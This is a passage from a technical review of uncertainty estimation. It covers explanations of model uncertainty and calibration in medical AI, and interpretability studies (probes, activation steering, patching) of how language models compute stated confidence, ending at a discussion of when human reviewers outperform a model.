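$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[H(Y \mid x_S) - H(Y \mid x_{S \cup \{j\}})\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out *j*, and $H(Y \mid x_S)$ is the entropy when the model is given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before *j*. With 40 features there are more than 500 billion such sets, so in practice the software has to sample them. A credit can be negative, for example when one test result contradicts another and makes the diagnosis less certain.

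This calculation accounts for the uncertainty that the features removed, but a doctor may want to know why 0.4 bits remain. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues used a variant that comes closer to answering this. It takes the difference between the entropy of the present case and the model's average entropy over all cases, and divides it among the features. A feature with positive credit makes this case more uncertain than usual.

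The variant gave sensible results in simple tests. For one film review, it traced much of the uncertainty to the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained." When Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in each of four small datasets, the credits identified the altered feature. In a simulation with half the data missing, the method ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.68 (chance is 0.5). Watson and colleagues did not test whether the credits help people.

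Watson and colleagues let developers choose which uncertainty estimate to explain, so their method works with many kinds of model, but it can't correct a bad estimate. If the entropy with both test results should be 0.9 bits and the model wrongly puts it at 0.4, the credits will still add up to 0.6. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller (2026) finds that researchers have tested explanations of uncertainty inconsistently and that none of eight measures is sufficient alone. One property she proposes, conveyance, concerns whether a deliberate increase in epistemic uncertainty is reflected in the features' credits. An explanation with perfect conveyance would still be wrong if the underlying estimate were wrong.

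### Uncertainty in the explanation

An explanation is often an estimate too. LIME, one of the most popular techniques, makes many randomly altered copies of an input and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the features' importance scores. A second run uses different random copies, so it can give different scores for the same prediction. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values in a similar way, has the same problem.

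*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within two years. For the same defendant, the importance scores LIME produced from 100 altered copies of the defendant's record contradicted those it produced from 2,000. A user who saw only one of the two explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

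Their versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, fit the linear formula with Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of one number. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) describes the average of the range as the importance score and a 95% interval as the measure of its uncertainty. For the defendant, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped, so the user could see that the most important feature was still unclear. With 2,000 copies the intervals were narrower, and the defendant's sex was clearly the most important feature.

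To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 copies and compared them with scores from 10,000. Depending on the data, the 95% intervals contained the 10,000-copy score 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% of the time for BayesSHAP. The Bayesian versions were also 53% more stable on average when the input changed slightly. The number of copies needed grows with the inverse square of the interval's width, so halving the width takes about four times as many runs of the model. For images of the digit 4, the number needed ranged from 200 to 20,000.

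Slack and colleagues also hid the parts of digit images that an explanation marked as most important, then asked 31 people to identify the digits. A better explanation should make the digits harder to identify. Participants made mistakes on 30.7% of the images with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME, so BayesLIME had found somewhat more informative parts. But the task did not involve reading the intervals, so the study can't show whether people understand or benefit from them.

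The intervals also cover only the error from using a limited number of random copies. If a linear formula describes the model badly near a particular input, more copies will produce a narrower interval around a misleading score. Slack and colleagues calculate a separate measure of how well the formula fits, which an interface would also need to show. Neither measure indicates whether the model had any basis for its prediction. For the vehicle with new camouflage, an explanation could have narrow intervals and a good fit even if the model's answer was meaningless.

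### Choosing or withholding an explanation

The model's uncertainty could help to identify such cases. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose using it to decide which explanation, if any, a person should receive. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the usual explanation and tells the user that the model lacks training for this case. When epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, the case lies where the classes overlap and a small change could reverse the answer, so the user gets a counterfactual. When both are low, the classes are well separated and the user gets a list of important features, which should be short and stable.

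To test the rule, Zhu and colleagues used the nearest training example with a different label as the counterfactual. If the rule is sound, cases with higher aleatoric uncertainty should have closer counterfactuals, so uncertainty and distance should be negatively correlated. When they estimated uncertainty from each case's nearest neighbours, they found correlations from −0.45 to −0.89 on ten datasets. Part of this result is built into the method, because the estimate is high when neighbouring examples have conflicting labels, and an example with a different label is then likely to be close. When they used the disagreement-based calculation described earlier with a random forest (a collection of decision trees), the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

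The results for lists of important features were also mixed. These lists should become less stable as aleatoric uncertainty rises. On wine data, the neighbour-based estimate at first gave a correlation in the wrong direction (−0.31), which became +0.52 after Zhu and colleagues removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. With the random forest, the same step weakened the expected correlation on breast-cancer data from 0.36 to 0.07. Two developers following the rule could therefore give the same patient different explanations because they estimated uncertainty differently. Zhu and colleagues did not ask users whether counterfactuals were easier to understand in ambiguous cases.

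They support withholding explanations mainly with individual examples, such as a glass sample that differed from the training data on the features its explanation ranked highest. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They measure epistemic uncertainty before computing an explanation. If the uncertainty is high, the system either uses a more thorough method that needs more computation or defers the explanation.

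One advantage of deferring explanations is that it saves computation. In experiments by Mikriukov and colleagues, LIME needed 5,000 runs of the model for each explanation, and the uncertainty estimate needed 50. Deferring half the explanations therefore reduced the total number of model runs to 0.01 + 0.5 = 51% of the original. The remaining explanations should also be more reliable. The researchers added noise to the inputs and measured how similar the ranking of features remained, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation.

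| Data | Random forest with SHAP: all cases | Least uncertain half | Neural network with LIME: all cases | Least uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Dry beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

The gains were clear for beans and rice but small or absent for wine, where the quality labels are subjective and epistemic uncertainty varied less from case to case. Deferral also discards stable explanations. When half the explanations from the random forest on beans were deferred, 99.6% of those remaining were stable, but 39% of all the stable ones had been discarded. Mikriukov and colleagues say that developers would have to set the threshold separately for each dataset.

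Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an explanation can be wrong in the same way every time. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed much more for cases with low epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that the explanations for those cases had identified features the model relied on. Confident predictions may also have changed more because they start further from even odds and have more room to move. The team also reports a perfect negative correlation between uncertainty and stability for photographs of leaves, but this compares averages at seven levels of added noise. The correlation would appear whenever noise raised uncertainty and lowered stability, even if uncertainty did not predict which photographs at the same noise level had more stable explanations.

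A doctor who receives no explanation for the most uncertain cases loses help where it may matter most. In those cases, the system could explain its uncertainty instead of its prediction. Tomsett and colleagues note that epistemic uncertainty can come from a feature unlike anything in the training data or from familiar features in a new combination, and that a decision-maker might follow up the two differently. An explanation of the uncertainty might distinguish these two sources, which a message that the model lacks training does not do.

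All these rules depend on an uncertainty estimate that rises when the model is given inputs it handles poorly. Mardhani's retinopathy classifier gave little warning of this on its second collection of photographs. A system that withheld explanations for the most uncertain fifth of those images would still have explained most of the missed diagnoses as if they were ordinary predictions.

### How calibration changes explanations

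Calibration can affect an explanation even when it leaves the model's answer unchanged. Many explanation techniques cover part of an image and measure how far the model's confidence falls, so their results depend on the confidence scale. Suppose a model is 99.9% confident that a photograph shows a finch. Covering the beak reduces this to 99% and covering the wing reduces it to 60%, so the beak appears to matter about one-fortieth as much as the wing. Calibrating the model by temperature scaling with a constant of 2 changes the three figures to 97%, 91% and 55%. The beak now appears to matter about one-seventh as much as the wing.

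Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, tested the effect on five combinations of network and image collection. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.07–0.20 to 0.02–0.05. After calibration, the maps of important pixels for the same images changed under all four explanation techniques, most of all under RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, which work by covering parts of the image.

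Most of these changes appear to be improvements. Scafarto and colleagues blurred the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. It should fall quickly if the map is accurate. Calibration made it fall faster for RISE and Meaningful Perturbation but had little effect for techniques based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel. Calibration also made Meaningful Perturbation's maps about ten times smoother and less sensitive to slight noise in the image. When the team varied the temperature for two networks, Meaningful Perturbation did best at the setting that calibrated the model.

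Scafarto and colleagues caution that researchers have not agreed on how to validate an explanation. Their blurring test tends to favour techniques that mark whole regions over those that mark fine details. They left three other techniques out of the paper after early experiments showed little effect. Their results are good evidence that calibration can improve some explanations, but don't establish how many techniques benefit.

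Later work finds that ordinary calibration isn't enough, because a model that is well calibrated on complete images can still be poorly calibrated on altered ones. An image with the wing covered differs from the training images, so the technique itself creates a small distribution shift. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) proves an upper limit on an explanation's error that depends on the model's worst calibration error across all altered versions of the input. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) therefore introduces ReCalX, which recalibrates the model for altered inputs. It made explanations more robust and, in a test that involves retraining the model, more accurate, while adding only milliseconds to each explanation.

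These results partly support the view that calibration comes first, because techniques that compute explanations from confidence scores need sound scores. They also show that someone who calibrates a model without considering how others will explain it may calibrate it on the wrong inputs.

### Explained uncertainty in medicine

The dependence can also run in the other direction, with an explanation contributing to the uncertainty estimate. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, present a method of this kind, egRUE. They train an extra network to reconstruct each input from the features that the model extracts. A poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unlike the training data. The method then gives more weight to errors in features that were important to the prediction:

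$$\text{uncertainty}(x) = \sum_j w_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature *j*, $\hat{x}_j$ is its reconstruction, and $w_j$ is its share of the total importance according to an explanation of the prediction. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the uncertainty, so the terms also explain the estimate.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks. A model wrongly predicted that he had lung cancer, with an uncertainty score of 0.916. Smoking contributed 0.48 of this, more than any other feature. An oncologist who saw the breakdown said the record's yes-or-no entry for smoking was insufficient and a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked. With only the total score, the oncologist would have known to be careful but not what to ask.

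egRUE did well on four medical datasets, though not always better than simpler methods. On retinal scans, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for an ensemble. On colorectal cancer records, the plain entropy of the prediction did equally well, at 0.81. egRUE's advantage was much larger under distribution shift. When Wang and colleagues mixed in retinal scans from another collection, egRUE identified the new scans with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the best established method.

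*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) found only a handful of user studies that tested explainable models with clinicians. Those on medical images each covered a single type of image or task. One of them gave ten radiologists both explanations and uncertainty information for detecting prostate lesions.

Wang and colleagues ran a smaller study, in which five medical experts each judged nine classifications of blood cells. The experts first saw the model's prediction and its uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions, so the score did not prevent overreliance. They then saw which parts of the image had contributed to the uncertainty and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had changed. Confidence tended to rise for correct predictions with low uncertainty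 and fall for wrong predictions with high uncertainty, as it should. The study had no comparison group, and it recorded changes in confidence rather than new decisions.

The results were mixed for the three predictions that were wrong but had low uncertainty scores. In 4 of the 15 responses to these predictions, the experts became more confident in the wrong answer after seeing the explanation. In all four, the expert said the explanation matched their own view of which features of the cell were uncertain. However, the uncertainty score attached to those features was too low.

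## The view that confidence should be read from inside the model

When a language model writes "I am 90% sure", it produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, by predicting what is likely to come next. The number might result from some assessment of the answer, or it might appear because confident phrases were common in the training data or because training rewarded answers that sounded sure. A calibration test measures how closely such numbers match how often the model is right, but it can't show which of these explanations is correct. Some researchers therefore study the calculations inside the model that lead to the number.

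This view combines two claims. The first is that only internal evidence can show whether a model's stated confidence reports a real self-assessment, and why it so often fails. The second, more practical claim is that internal activity contains signs of error that don't appear in the answer, so developers can use it to build a better confidence estimate. The second claim doesn't follow from the first and has weaker support.

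An older way to see inside a model is to choose one simple enough to read. A short decision tree uses a few questions to sort patients into groups, and its confidence that a patient has a disease is the share of past patients in the same group who had it. A doctor can see where the number came from and how many patients it is based on. The number can still be wrong at a new hospital, and the approach only suits tasks with a few meaningful inputs. A language model has billions of unlabeled parameters, so researchers need indirect methods.

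### Probes, steering and patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. The calculation for each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones.

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether an answer is correct:

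1. Run the model on a few thousand questions and record the activations at one token and one layer.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.
4. Test the weighted sum on new questions.

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the weighted sum measures how far a case lies along it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

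Activation steering tests for use. Researchers average the activations from cases where the model stated high confidence, subtract the average from cases where it stated low confidence, and add the difference to the activations in a new case:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a positive $\alpha$ raises the model's stated confidence and a negative one lowers it, the direction $v$ affects that confidence.

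Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Researchers might damage the input so that the model's stated confidence drops sharply, then restore the original activations at a single token. If the confidence returns, the activations at that token carried enough information to produce it.

### Where the number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers. They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when asked or has already done so by the time it finishes answering. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Since the line break comes before the instructions,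 its activations can't depend on them.

Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating, had the most effect at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms its confidence as it produces the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

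Patching gave a similar result. The team replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which dropped the model's stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those of the next token recovered none. One would expect only partial recovery, since the damage remained everywhere else.

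To test whether the line break stored confidence in the answer or only the answer's content, the team swapped activations between questions. They took 400 questions on which the model had stated high confidence and replaced the line break's activations with those from another question of similar length. Replacements from other high-confidence questions served as a control, showing how much any foreign activations would disturb the rating. Replacements from low-confidence questions lowered the rating further, and the reverse swap raised the ratings of low-confidence questions. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same throughout, so the swapped activations must have carried something about confidence.

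It is a simplification to say that the information is stored in a single place. With a very short prompt, preventing the last token from attending to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control. With the full instructions, blocking attention in this way had no such effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but erasing the line break's activations made no difference because the written reasoning carried the same information. The prompt also began by introducing a question and an earlier answer, which may have hinted that some judgement would follow.

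Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stored confidence merely repeats the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence between questions. Adding the line break's activations explained a further 38%. They describe this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

A richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate. In the same experiment, the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Some of the extra information may therefore be about something other than correctness.

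### An estimate of accuracy that doesn't reach the text

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for information about accuracy in the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5). They measured a model's accuracy on each question by having it answer 50 times and counting how often it was right. They then fitted a probe to predict that accuracy from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In Qwen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy.

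A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked to rate, without solving the problem, its chance of solving it. Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Suppose a model had only two activations, one that determines the confidence it states and another that tracks how likely it is to be right. A probe could read the second perfectly, but the stated confidence would not depend on it. Miao and Ungar argue that real models work roughly this way, and that they are overconfident because their stated confidence does not reflect information already inside them.

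Real activations are more complicated than this, and two probes at right angles can still give related readings. Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. After they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, a probe could still predict stated confidence 96% to 99% as well as before. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40, in one layer. The two signals are therefore related, but only weakly.

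The relationship also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar calculated the confidence and accuracy directions from differences between average activations, as in steering, instead of using probe weights. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, meaning that the direction for higher stated confidence pointed away from the direction for accuracy.

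Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates confidence. However, their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal is therefore better evidence that asking for both tasks changes the model's internal state than that reasoning itself inflates confidence.

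They used these findings to correct stated confidence in two stages. First, the accuracy probe estimates the chance that the model will solve a question, and this estimate is calibrated on held-out questions. Second, they steer the model to state the calibrated estimate. To find the right steering strength, Miao and Ungar tried a range of strengths on other questions and recorded the model's average stated confidence at each. For example, Llama's average stated confidence on maths questions was 45% without steering, 37% at a strength of −0.25 and 71% at +0.5. A question with an estimated accuracy of 71% would therefore need a strength of about +0.5. The model states its confidence in a separate run, so the steering can't affect its solution.

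On maths questions, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe the gain as four- to sevenfold, but these figures range from 3.4-fold for Qwen to 10.6-fold for Mistral.

The second stage, steering, adds nothing to the estimate, because it makes the model write a number that the probe has already supplied. A developer could display the probe's figure and skip steering, which in these tests included averaging 50 ratings for each question. Miao and Ungar compared their method with the uncorrected models and a prompting technique, but not with the probe's own estimate or a simple recalibration of the stated numbers. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the probe contains useful information and that steering can control the text, but weak evidence that a product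 should combine the two.

### Confidence as commitment

Even if stated confidence has little to do with accuracy, it may affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions and the option of not answering. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards low confidence made it decline 66.5% of the questions, and steering it towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. The internal signal evidently influences the model's behaviour as well as what it says.

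A model doesn't necessarily follow a confidence threshold that a user sets. When the team told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, it declined far too often. At a threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer questions on which its calibrated token probability was 80%. In all four models tested, adding stated confidence to token probabilities helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even though stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at predicting which answers were right.

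*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed up this oddity in eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown the question and its answer again and decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The earlier rating predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set and wording. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

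The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence measures commitment, because a large gap could appear even if the ratings were only estimates of correctness. For example, a model could give honest estimates and withhold every answer it rates below 60%. Its ratings would then predict perfectly which answers it withholds, but they would predict correctness less well, because some answers rated 50% would be right and some rated 80% would be wrong.

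To deal with this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for and tested the remainder. In models that answer without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). This supports the commitment account if token probabilities capture most of the available evidence about correctness. That assumption is reasonable for a model that picks an option in a single token, but less safe for reasoning models, whose stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons.

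Kumaran also fitted probes in Gemma 4 31B at the token immediately after the answer. One probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later keep its answer, although the model had not yet been asked to decide. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the inflation of stated confidence to particular parts of two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They took wrong answers that the model had rated highly and, in a copy of each prompt, replaced the model's answer with the correct one. They selected the cases where this sharply lowered the confidence and calculated which connections inside the model were responsible for the difference. Fewer than 0.6% of the possible connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of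 the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones.

A control experiment changed what this circuit appeared to be doing. Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, who was a politician. Across many such questions, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct one, a plausible wrong one such as "priest", or an unrelated phrase such as "board game". All three kinds of replacement lowered the model's confidence by a similar amount and largely involved the same components. The circuit therefore supported high confidence in whatever the model had answered, rather than responding to whether the answer was true.

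This finding applies only to the cases the team selected. In other cases, the correct answer raised the model's confidence, and none of the ten most important components in those cases were among the ten that inflated confidence. These small models may therefore have a separate mechanism that sometimes responds to whether an answer is correct, but Zhao and colleagues did not study it further.

### Whether the findings conflict

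Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues present stated confidence as the product of sophisticated self-evaluation, whereas Miao and Ungar present it as a number detached from what the model could report. The two teams measured different things, so they disagree less than they appear to.

| | Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters, without that training |
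| Main questions | Trivia | Mathematics |
| When the model rates its confidence | After the answer | Before or without an answer |
| What the internal tests measured | What produces the stated number | Whether the number and actual accuracy share a direction |

A model can compute confidence automatically, store it and retrieve it faithfully even if the stored value is a poor guide to accuracy. The first paper shows that stated confidence has a real internal source, but not that this source tracks the truth well. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads the activations before the model answers, so it estimates how hard a question is for the model and can't be used to judge whether a particular answer is right.

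The later work on commitment is consistent with both sets of results. It examined Gemma 3 27B as well as Gemma 4 and again found that the direction for standing by an answer was nearly at right angles to the direction for correctness. The signal the model stores after its answer could mainly reflect how likely it is to stand by that answer. This would explain why the signal contains more than token probabilities without being more accurate. A direct test would measure stated confidence, commitment and accuracy in the same model, at the same token and with the same prompt, but nobody has yet reported all three together.

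### How much more there is to read

The practical case for reading confidence from inside the model depends on activations containing information about correctness that developers can't get more easily from outside it. A weak link between stated confidence and accuracy isn't enough to show this. The evidence is mixed. The following figures are AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

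| Model and task | Signals from the model's output | Probe on its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, open trivia questions | 0.70 (token probabilities) | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B, multiple-choice facts | 0.62 (token probabilities) | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B, multiple-choice facts | about 0.66 (token probabilities and stated confidence combined) | 0.66 |

The first row, from Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, is a good argument for looking inside the model. The small Gemma model gave almost 98% of its answers the maximum confidence, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of just 0.55. The second row comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, and the third from Kumaran's study of commitment. In both, the probe added no information about correctness beyond what the outputs already provided.

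The type of question may explain the difference. When a model picks one of four options, the probabilities of the four option tokens summarise its evidence well. In an open answer, the evidence is spread across the probabilities of several words, some of which depend more on phrasing than on fact, so a probe may add more. The experiments also differed in model size and in the token they examined, and no study has varied these one at a time.

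### Correction from inside and outside

A developer who only wants better calibrated numbers can use Platt scaling, which is easier than altering activations. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated confidence into a probability, using a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues compared it with their own correction, which steers the ten components most responsible for inflated confidence. The figures are expected calibration errors (ECEs).

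| Model and question set | Uncorrected | Best internal steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling, which fits a curve with only two parameters, corrected the confidence scores better than the internal method in all four cases. Zhao and colleagues say they did not set out to beat such methods, and the large effect of steering so few components supports their account of where the inflation arises.

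Platt scaling can't improve AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Cacioli's model was right on 57% of the trivia questions and gave nearly all of them maximum confidence, so recalibration would turn nearly every rating into about 57%. Only a new source of information can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Activations might provide that information, but even token probabilities would help.

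The new information can also reach users through training. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to end its reasoning with a confidence *p*. It received a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a correct answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is *q*, the average reward is

$$q(2p-p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2,$$

which is highest when *p* = *q*. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.27 by stating 90% and +0.09 by stating 30%.

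Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The trained model's Brier score was 0.166, lower than the roughly 0.23 it would have got by stating 36% every time, so its stated confidence also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Guo, Gu and colleagues examined the activations behind the confidence digits and found that the original model already had a rough ordering from low to high confidence, which training sharpened. This agrees with Miao and Ungar's idea of a faulty readout, although it doesn't rule out that training also created some new information.

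The same team trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning became doubtful, so that a program could look up evidence before the model settled on an answer. A probe on the activations near the marker was then used to determine whether a search was worthwhile. Together, the marker and probe triggered a search for 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% for the untrained model. This internal signal came early enough to change the answer, unlike a single confidence score at the end.

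Cacioli's experiment shows how easily such training can fail. Cacioli preregistered a plan to have Gemma 3 4B answer each training question ten times, then train it to output a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only questions on which its most common answer was correct. Almost every remaining example therefore had a target of 95%, and the model learned to output 95%. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

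With the excluded questions restored, the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance, so the improvement didn't come from practice with the format. But the model now used only two ratings. Answers it marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those it marked 5% were right 22% of the time. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli treats this second result as exploratory because the plan changed after the first had failed.

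### Larger models and people without access

Most of the evidence from inside models comes from open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, answering short questions that researchers can mark automatically. A legal memo or a treatment plan may be partly right, so someone would have to define "correct" before training a probe to detect it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also kept the wording of each prompt fixed, so it is unclear whether an instruction to sound cautious would change the stored signal or only the wording of the answer.

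The best evidence on frontier models is behavioural. Kumaran's eight models included Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, which answered questions up to the level of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard expert problems. In the four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, so the pattern isn't limited to small models. Kumaran did not examine these models' activations, so it is unknown whether the same internal mechanism produces the pattern. Companies had also released more capable models by December 2026. Kimi K2 and another of the four, GPT-oss-120B, are open, so a team with enough hardware could repeat the internal experiments on them.

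A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet receives text and sometimes token probabilities, but no activations, so it can't fit a probe or steer the model. It depends on the developer to supply an internal estimate or train the model to state one, and it would still have to check the numbers against its own cases. The hospital can apply Platt scaling itself once it has enough answers marked right or wrong.

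### A test under distribution shift

Internal signals would be most valuable on data unlike the data used to fit an external calibration method, where that method is weakest. Supporters can argue that a model's internal signals of difficulty should carry over to new subjects better than a curve fitted to old answers. But a probe that reads those signals is also a small classifier fitted to past cases, and it could fail on new ones just as Mardhani's retinopathy classifier failed on a second collection of photographs.

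The existing results don't settle the matter. Miao and Ungar used a steering direction taken from maths questions to raise and lower stated confidence on general knowledge. They did not report whether the accuracy probe, which sets how far to steer, also worked on the new subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that at least eight of the ten main components were the same across question sets, which is some reason to hope that a correction would transfer, but they compared it with Platt scaling only on familiar data. Cacioli's retrained model comes closest to a test. Its AUROC was 0.774 on trivia, the subject of its training, and 0.616 on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions. That was still better than the original model's 0.535, but most of the gain was lost.

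A fair experiment would fit several methods to the same marked answers in one subject, such as common illnesses, and apply them unchanged to another, such as rare illnesses. The methods should include Platt scaling of stated confidence, recalibrated token probabilities and a probe whose estimate is shown directly to the user. The researchers would then add marked answers from the new subject, a few at a time, and record how many each method needed to perform as well as it did on the first.

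Studies comparing probes with token probabilities would have to report discrimination as well as calibration error. Internal signals would be worth using if the probe caught more of the new errors than token probabilities did for the same number of checks, or regained its calibration with fewer marked answers. If token probabilities did equally well, developers would have little reason to examine the model's internals except to find out why its stated confidence goes wrong.

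## The view that the person's decision is the place to start

A confidence estimate prevents a mistake only if someone acts differently because of it. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in human factors, the older field that studies how people work with machines, would therefore start with the person making the decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* sorts the influences on reliance into three groups: how likely people think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Displaying the model's confidence addresses only the first of these directly.

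A developer who takes this view would first ask what the doctor is choosing between, what the doctor knows that the photograph doesn't show, and what a check would cost. The answers might show that a better estimate is unnecessary. If a clinic refers every patient with certain symptoms to a specialist, a more precise confidence estimate for those patients would not change the decision to refer them.

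### When a person improves on the model

Low confidence is a reason to hand a case to a person only if the person does better than the model on cases of that kind. Suppose a clinic's model has low confidence on 40 photographs and is right on 24 of them (60%). If the clinic hands all 40 to a doctor who is right on 55% of them, it gets 22 correct answers, two fewer than the model gave. A doctor who is right on 75% of them gets 30, six more than the model.

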